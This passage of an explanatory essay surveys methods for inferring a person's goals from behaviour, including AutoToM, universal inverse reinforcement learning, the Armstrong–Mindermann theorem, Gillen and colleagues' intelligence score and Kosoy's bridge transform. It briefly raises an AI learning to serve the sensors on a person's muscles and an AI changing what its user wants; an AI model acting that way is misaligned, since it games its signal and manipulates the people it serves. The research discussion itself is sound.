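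Even perfect prediction of a person's behaviour would not always reveal what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would keep smoking in almost any circumstances, even if an effective treatment existed. His behaviour fits both the hypothesis that he values smoking and the hypothesis that he is addicted and does not value it. They mention the proposal to give more weight to choices people make after long reflection, but say that it is hard to turn into a practical algorithm.

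Even deciding what counts as an action can be difficult. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, software that labels the blow as a choice is already treating it as evidence of the pilot's values. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) name the three most common assumptions about behaviour: that agents act optimally, that they are noisily rational in the way described above, and that they act as randomly as their goals allow. Skalse and Abate consider human behaviour much more complex than any of these.

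### Choosing the variables automatically

Several recent systems use language models to write the list of possible goals. The most complete is *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which was built to answer questions about what people in stories and videos want or believe. A language model first picks out the visible facts and actions, then proposes a small network with only the mental variables that the question seems to need. It suggests a few possible values for each variable and estimates each conditional probability in the network. *AutoToM* then uses ordinary arithmetic to combine these probabilities into a posterior.

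AutoToM scores a network M for a question q by

U(M, q) = −H(answer) − α × (number of latent variables)

where H is the entropy of the posterior over answers and α is now the price of a variable. If the score is too low, the system tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or a belief about someone else's mind, and keeps whichever raises the score most. If none helps, it brings in an earlier moment of the story and tries again.

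In one example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them, and she starts making a bouquet with them. The question is whether she believes they are still fresh. The first network has variables for the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes. It gives each answer a probability of 0.5, for an entropy of 0.693, and its two latent variables add a penalty of 0.04. The system then adds variables for her goal and her action. She wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses, which makes sense if she thinks they are fresh.

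An early version of the paper tests AutoToM on five sets of questions, with GPT-4o as its language model. AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly on average, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 82.7% for a version with networks specified by hand. Choosing the variables automatically was therefore only 1.8 percentage points less accurate than human design. The gain over GPT-4o alone was largest on questions about long records of household activity, where accuracy rose from 44.0% to 75.5%. The comparison with GPT-4o is less informative now, because much stronger language models have appeared since.

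One weakness of the scoring rule is that it rewards confidence rather than how well the network explains the behaviour. One valley trip left Ana with an entropy of 0.53 when she assumed that her customer gave ice a probability of 0.5, but 0.66 when she allowed for two possible beliefs. The rule also penalises the extra variable, so it would reject the belief variable even if the customer's fear of ice were the real reason for the trip. The marginal likelihood that Baker and colleagues used does not favour confident answers in this way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system sometimes misses a relevant variable, and that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses or misjudges similar ones.

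Other systems automate different parts of the process. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generates hypotheses about an agent's preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under each one, so nobody has to define the possible goals in advance. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) adds up the log-likelihoods of the agent's actions under each goal and picks the goal with the highest total, which is equivalent to giving all goals equal priors. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) builds a new model of the agent and its environment for each case. A planning algorithm then infers goals, beliefs and the costs of actions together, so the likelihoods come from planning rather than from a language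 model's estimates.

All these methods can still miss the true goal, because a goal that the language model never generates has a prior of zero, like the landslide that neither Ana nor Ben considered. Language models are trained on text about far more goals than a researcher could list by hand, so these methods should miss the true goal less often with familiar human behaviour. There is less reason to expect a language model to help with an agent whose goals nobody has written about.

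*MindZero* (2026) goes further and removes the explicit calculation. It trains a language model to produce the hypotheses and their posterior probabilities directly, because planning under every possible goal takes too long for an assistant that has to keep up with a person. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes a method of this kind that uses a planner's estimates of how likely the actions are as the training signal, so nobody has to label mental states. These methods are faster, but their results are harder to check. A person can inspect the network that AutoToM produces for a missing belief or an implausible likelihood, while a posterior that comes straight from a language model has no such intermediate steps.

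## Inferring goals with a simplicity prior over all utility functions

A list of goals written by a person or a language model can leave out the true one. An observer can avoid this by giving each computable utility function u a prior weight of 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵘ⁾, where l(u) is the length of its program in bits, as Solomonoff induction does for hypotheses about the world. This prior includes every goal that a program can express, so nobody has to think of the true one in advance.

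### Running AIXI backwards

Orseau and colleagues call this universal inverse reinforcement learning. Their experiments with balloons used four goals, but their definition covers all of them:

M_g = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵘ⁾ × π_u(actions | observations), summed over all computable u

Here π_u is the probability that an agent pursuing u would take the observed actions, if it usually takes the best action but sometimes makes a mistake. Dividing the term for one utility function by the whole sum gives that function's posterior probability. The agent need not know its environment, since it can start with a mixture of possible environments and update on what it sees, as AIXI does. While AIXI works out the best actions for a given reward, this observer infers which rewards would have led AIXI to take the observed actions.

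No computer could do this exactly, because it would have to plan for every program that defines a utility function. But the definition does show how such an observer would treat odd behaviour. Suppose the agent has four moves, one of which is best at each step. If it makes k mistakes in T steps, averaging over all possible error rates gives its path a probability of

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k) × 3ᵏ]

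A single mistake in 20 steps therefore divides the probability by 20 × 3 = 60, a penalty of 5.9 bits. The observer could instead suppose that the agent wanted to make that move. Specifying the step takes 4.3 bits and the move 1.6, which also adds up to 5.9, but the program needs a few more bits to mark the exception. The observer will therefore tend to treat the move as a mistake.

However, the observer can mistake regular errors for goals. If the agent turns left instead of making its best move at every tenth step, explaining the ten mistakes in 100 steps takes about 60 bits. A rule that rewards a left turn at every tenth step would probably take fewer bits, so the observer would conclude that the agent likes turning left. Human biases are regular in this way, so the observer could easily take them for things people want.

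### Agents inside devices

Orseau and colleagues also consider a Solomonoff prior for the devices that they compare with agents. The devices then include an interpreter, a program that takes a utility function and computes what an agent pursuing it would do. If the interpreter is c bits long, any agent whose goal takes l(u) bits is also a device of at most l(u) + c bits, so the evidence can never favour agents by more than 2ᶜ to 1.

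With a 10-bit interpreter, the limit would be 1,024 to 1, far below the 98,000 to 1 for the clumsy trip to the blue balloon. A real planning program would be much longer than 10 bits, so the limit would matter only after a lot of evidence.

A speed prior makes the interpreter much less useful, because it penalizes a device that contains a planner for all the time the device spends planning. The agent description has no such penalty, since the observer does the planning when calculating π_u. Orseau and colleagues point out that almost everything might then look like an agent. They suggest reducing the weight of each goal from 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵘ⁾ to 2⁻²ˡ⁽ᵘ⁾, which would make a 20-bit goal about a million times less probable. This correction is crude because it depends on the goal's length, not on how hard the goal is to plan for. For example, "win at go" is a short goal that takes a huge amount of planning.

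### Separating the planner from the goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a simplicity prior is not enough to infer both how an agent plans and what it wants. An observer might use such a prior to avoid mistaking biases for desires, because it lets a short description of a biased planner compete with a long list of odd desires.

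Armstrong and Mindermann define a policy π as a rule that gives an action for every state, and a reward function R as a rule that gives every action in every state a number from −1 to 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer or in more situations would add no information.

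Without a prior, every reward function is possible, because a planner could ignore its reward and always output the agent's policy π. Whatever an assistant then does to try to help the agent, for some reward function its regret (how far it falls short of the best policy) is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

A simplicity prior would normally rule out such far-fetched explanations. In this case it favours them. Suppose Ana's customer takes the valley on frosty mornings and the pass on all others. Three pairs that fit the customer's behaviour are easy to build from the policy alone:

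- The planner ignores its reward, and the reward is always 0. The customer drives this way without wanting anything.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for each action the customer takes and 0 for any other. The customer wants to do exactly what they do.
- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for each action the customer takes and 0 for any other. The customer hates everything they do and does it anyway.

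The proof starts with the shortest planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour. A short program can apply that pair's planner to its reward to get π, and another can turn π into any of the three pairs above. If the two programs total c bits, each of those three pairs is at most c bits longer than the starting pair.

A similar argument applies to a reward and its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as if its sign were reversed. Then −p with the reward −R produces exactly the same behaviour as p with R, and the two pairs differ in description length by only a few bits. A customer who skilfully pursues quick and safe deliveries is therefore about as simple to describe as one who wants slow and dangerous deliveries but plans as if they wanted the opposite.

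These results require a "reasonable" programming language, in which the conversions are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody knows how to define such a language in general. One could design a language in which the true planner and reward have a one-bit program, but that language would already contain the information the observer was looking for.

They also conjecture that the true pair is considerably longer than the three degenerate ones. The true pair has to specify how large each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair also has to reflect human judgements about what counts as a mistake, which differ between cultures, between people, and even in one person when the order of the questions changes. A full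 description of someone's behaviour doesn't determine those judgements, so specifying them takes extra bits.

The argument seems right for human beings, but even without it the observer would have trouble identifying the true reward. Suppose the policy takes 500 bits to describe, the true reward 100 bits, and the true pair of planner and reward 800 bits. The true reward also fits the behaviour if the planner ignores it, and that pair takes only about 600 bits. The pair with zero reward takes 500. The observer therefore thinks zero reward is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the true one. This was already the ratio in the prior, so complete knowledge of the person's behaviour hasn't helped to decide between them.

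### Scoring intelligence

One possible solution is to assume that the person is fairly good at getting what they want. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (Gillen et al., 2022) builds this assumption into a formula. The paper simplifies PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), Kosoy's proposal for an AI that works out who its user is and what that user wants.

In the simplified version, an AI learns a world model by predicting its observations. It then looks for its operator in that model, infers the operator's utility function, and searches for actions that serve it. The inference uses a score for how intelligently a policy π serves a utility function U:

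g(π | U) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as π under U)

"Does at least as well" refers to expected utility, averaged over a probability distribution of possible worlds. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as π, the score is 10 bits. The posterior for each utility function is then

P(U | π) ∝ 2ᵍ × 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵁ⁾

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. One extra bit of complexity has to make the policy look twice as impressive to be worthwhile.

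Suppose Ana's customer is either impatient or patient, and a random policy is equally likely to be any of three: always take the pass, always take the valley, or take the valley only after frost. The utilities and probabilities are the ones Ana began with, so there is frost on 32% of mornings. An impatient customer who takes the valley only after frost gets an average utility of 7.68, which is 0.32 × 4 from the valley plus 0.64 × 10 from clear mornings on the pass.

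| Customer's policy | Value if impatient | Value if patient | Probability of patience, if both functions are equally long | The same, if the patient function is 2 bits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the pass | 8 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Always the valley | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Valley only after frost | 7.68 | 8.96 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

In the last row, two of the three policies do at least as well for an impatient customer, so 2ᵍ is 1.5. Only one does for a patient customer, so 2ᵍ is 3. If the two utility functions are equally long, patience is therefore twice as probable as impatience. If the function for patience is two bits longer, impatience is twice as probable.

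The middle row is odd because the intelligence score gives patience a probability of 0.5, even though a customer who always takes the valley loses 4 points compared with the best policy if impatient and only 0.96 if patient. Noisy rationality with α = 1, applied to whole policies, would give patience a probability of 0.95. The intelligence score differs because it only counts how many policies do at least as well and ignores how much better they are. With realistic numbers of policies, the score would be much finer-grained, but it would still depend only on rank.

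### A simplicity prior on one node

In a footnote, Gillen and colleagues derive the formula as inference in a Bayesian network:

world model → policy → g ← utility function

A further arrow leads from g to g′, a noisy observation of how intelligent the operator is. The AI knows the world model and g′ and has to infer the utility function:

P(U | world model, g′) ∝ P(U) × Σ P(π | world model) × P(g′ | π, U), summed over all policies π

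If P(g′ | π, U) is proportional to 2ᵍ and P(U) is 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵁ⁾, this gives the earlier posterior, averaged over the AI's uncertainty about the policy. For example, if the AI assigns 90% probability to the customer taking the valley only after frost and 10% to them always taking the pass, the probability of patience falls from 0.67 to 0.63.

The network combines the two approaches to world models. A person specified its five variables and the arrows between them, but the prior on one variable covers every program that defines a utility function.

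The network has no arrow from the utility function to the policy, unlike the usual model in which goals cause actions. The utility function and the policy are independent until the AI takes g′ into account, just as ice and landslides were independent until Ana heard that the pass was closed. All the information about the operator's goal therefore comes from the belief that the operator is intelligent. That belief is an assumption, because nobody can measure g without already knowing the goal. Gillen and colleagues add that the likelihood should rise with g and then fall, because people are intelligent but not perfect.

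### Does the score defeat the theorem?

When a commenter raised Armstrong's result, Gillen and colleagues replied that their prior avoids the problem by favouring more intelligent agents. We can test this reply with the earlier figures, where the policy takes 500 bits and the true reward takes 100. Suppose a random policy is a random program, so that a policy of n bits has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose also that one in 2²⁵⁰ such policies serves the true reward as well as the person does.

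| What the person wants | Length of planner and reward together | g | Length of reward | g minus length of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true goal | 800 | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| Nothing | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To do exactly what they do | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| To avoid everything they do | 500 | 0 | 500 | −500 |
| The opposite of the true goal | 800 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The true goal is 300 bits worse than the alternatives when judged by length alone, but 150 bits better with the intelligence score. Zero reward gains nothing from this score because every policy serves it equally well, and the opposite goal gains nothing because almost any policy would serve it better than the person's does. The score also includes no penalty for describing the person's biases.

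However, the result depends on how the random policies are chosen. Suppose the person makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices and every pattern of choices is equally likely. The contrived goal of doing exactly what they do would then have a g of 1,000 and a total of 500. If one pattern in 2⁴⁰⁰ served the true goal as well as the person's actual choices do, the true goal would have a lower total, only 300. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, considers measures of agency that use a simplicity prior over policies, and expects the contrived goal to fail when the measure penalises complexity properly. Such a goal then gains only as many bits in g as it needs to describe the policy.

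The score also fails if the person is not competent enough. In the table, a g of 60 would give the true goal a score of −40, below the score for wanting nothing. The person's behaviour may also serve some simpler goal better than the one they would endorse. For example, someone who eats too many sweets is quite good at collecting sugar, so the score might favour that goal. Gillen and colleagues recognise this danger but think it more likely that people are close enough to maximising something they would endorse. Their working example has very few goals, policies and worlds, so it cannot show whether this is true of people.

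Competence is therefore an extra assumption about the planner, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. The theorem still holds for an observer who relies on simplicity alone. Kosoy nevertheless disagrees with their more pessimistic conclusion and argues that behaviour can reveal a utility function if the agent is capable enough. There may be no sensible way to assign a goal to a rock, but the ambiguity should shrink as agency increases.

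Kosoy tried to make this precise for AIXI, conjecturing that if AIXI has the same best policy for two utility functions under the same prior over environments, the two functions must agree near every history except in their scale and zero point. Kosoy later marked the conjecture as false in that form, though other versions may be true. Even if one is, the inference might be exact only for perfect agents, who need no help. For anyone else, an assistant's errors about the goal could cancel out the benefit of its better planning.

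In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) adapt a method from inverse reinforcement learning to measure how far a system's behaviour is directed at a known utility function, or at any utility function in a given class. They provide algorithms for computing the measure, but the modeller has to supply the class.

### Which prior, which worlds, which variables

Gillen and colleagues don't know which simplicity prior over utility functions would lead to what people want, or how to recognise a good one. They also doubt that their formula should count a bit of simplicity exactly as much as a bit of intelligence, and suggest finding the right balance by testing the method on simple agents whose goals are known.

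The choice of possible worlds is just as difficult. If the AI averages over its current beliefs about the world, the results may depend on incidental facts about the person's situation. A very capable person who is about to die would score badly, because no policy could achieve much in the time left. Starting the comparison at the beginning of the person's life would avoid this, but it seems strange and is hard to define. A simplicity prior over worlds, as in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, would give most of the weight to extremely simple worlds that are nothing like ours, so someone good at running a business might look no more intelligent than someone good at a trivial puzzle.

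A more serious problem is that the utility functions take the world model's latent variables as inputs, and these may not match human concepts. Suppose the customer's happiness takes 1,000 bits to define in the AI's variables, while the number of doors that close each day takes 10. The prior probability that the customer wants doors to close is then 2⁹⁹⁰ times the probability that they want to be happy, and their behaviour would have to provide 990 bits of evidence to overcome this. If happiness is close to a natural latent, the AI might already have a variable for it, and the difference could be small.

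The AI also has to find the person in its world model. A search for intelligent computations may turn up chess programs, thermometers or evolution, some of which pursue simpler goals than a human or pursue them better. Nobody knows how to list the computations that a neural network's world model contains. One commenter objected that tools powerful enough to find the operator's policy in the model should be able to find the operator's preferences directly, which would make the formula unnecessary. Gillen and colleagues answered that the formula reduces what the tools have to do. The tools could propose thousands of computations, most of them not agents, and the score would pick out the few that pursue goals well. This answer is reasonable if someone first works out what the tools should search through.

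### The bridge transform

Kosoy's own proposal uses the bridge transform to find the agents. This operation, from infra-Bayesian physicalism, works out which programs the physical world is running.

In an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained how to tell whether the physical world is running a given program. For a program that outputs either 0 or 1, the test compares what the world would be like if the output were 0 with what it would be like if the output were 1. If the two descriptions are identical, the world is not running the program, and if they have nothing in common, it is. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the program is running.

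Suppose a computer in Ana's van selects the road. If its program had output the valley instead of the pass, the van would be in a different place, so the world is running that program. By contrast, nothing on the mountain would change if some digit of π that nobody has calculated were a 7 instead of a 3.

The comparison only makes sense if the agent can treat both outputs as possible. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that it fails with ordinary probabilities, under which nearly every program counts as always running. They therefore use sets of probability distributions, which can leave the output of a computation completely open. An agent with such beliefs chooses the action with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set.

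In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives three reasons why an assistant needs something like this before it can infer a person's goals. First, the assistant can only observe what the person does in situations that arise, whereas a program also determines what the person would do in others. Second, it isn't obvious where the person ends and the environment begins, since the "actions" might be muscle movements, signals at the surface of the brain or even inner speech. Third, an AI that receives data from sensors on someone's muscles may learn to serve the sensors. An AI that looks for programs the universe is running, and then scores them as agents, would not depend on where the sensors were.

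The AI would identify its user as the agent with which it had a close causal connection when it started up, such as a person reading everything on its screen while a camera films them. It would infer that person's goals only from the program as it was before the AI could influence it, so it would gain nothing by changing what the person wants. Kosoy now calls the proposal Physicalist Superimitation and still describes it as informal.

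Kosoy and Appel's theory also addresses the problem of alien variables, by defining goals over computations instead of physical states. For example, an agent that wants diamonds would want the computations that define diamonds to run, whatever the world turned out to be made of. The same list of computations is available under every physical theory, so the goal still applies when the world model changes.

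However, the mathematics requires that running more computations never makes things worse, a condition called the monotonicity principle. Suppose an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green one. It may prefer red to green, but it must like seeing both at least as much as seeing either, and it must rank seeing neither last. The principle also implies that the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome and that creating an extra world full of misery can never be bad. Most people would disagree. Kosoy calls this the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution known to Kosoy requires accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

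### Evidence from inside the agent

An observer with access to a person's program would know more than one who saw only their behaviour. It might find, for example, that the person's brain estimates the danger of each road and then picks the safer one. This looks like good evidence against the hypothesis that the person wants nothing. Kosoy speculates that a fuller theory would treat part of a person's mental life as actions and observations on an internal computer, so that their "policy" would include some of their thoughts.

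This doesn't escape the theorem by itself. The proof works for any policy, including one that records a person's thoughts, and the three degenerate pairs can be built from that policy too. The observer has to assume that a quantity the brain estimates before choosing is probably something the person cares about. This assumption is much more natural than most, but the observer cannot derive it from the brain data. It could also be wrong for an addict whose brain gives a very high value to a drug they want to give up.

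Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think people must share some assumptions beyond simplicity, because we routinely judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and our judgements often agree, even though the theorem applies to us too. If a few of these assumptions were enough, an observer could learn the rest from data.

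People's own views about their mistakes are a natural source. Kosoy observes that people who learn about a bias often recognise it as irrational and change how they act, which suggests that the bias was not part of what they wanted. One commenter on *Finding Goals in the World Model* argues that an AI should model people as they want to be modelled, so that its inferences about their preferences affect which model of them it chooses. The commenter had not formalised this, because any attempt so far would hide the hard parts in undefined functions. The proposal is also circular, since the AI needs some model of people to work out how they want to be modelled. Still, it shows that the model that best predicts a person's behaviour may not be the right model of their goals.

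Another source is the goals that people invent. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, collected single-player games that people made up in a simulated room, and translated each into a program that scores a player's behaviour. From these examples they learned a function that rates how human-like a program is, and used it to generate new games. Human judges could not tell the new games from people's own when the new games came from parts of the program space where people's games were found. The function's ratings also predicted which games people would find more fun. A prior learned in this way could replace raw program length in the formulas above, and it would give little weight to goals such as "do exactly what I do". But games such as throwing balls into bins are very different from what people want out of life, and Davidson and colleagues started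 with goals that people had stated, so they did not have to separate people's goals from their mistakes.
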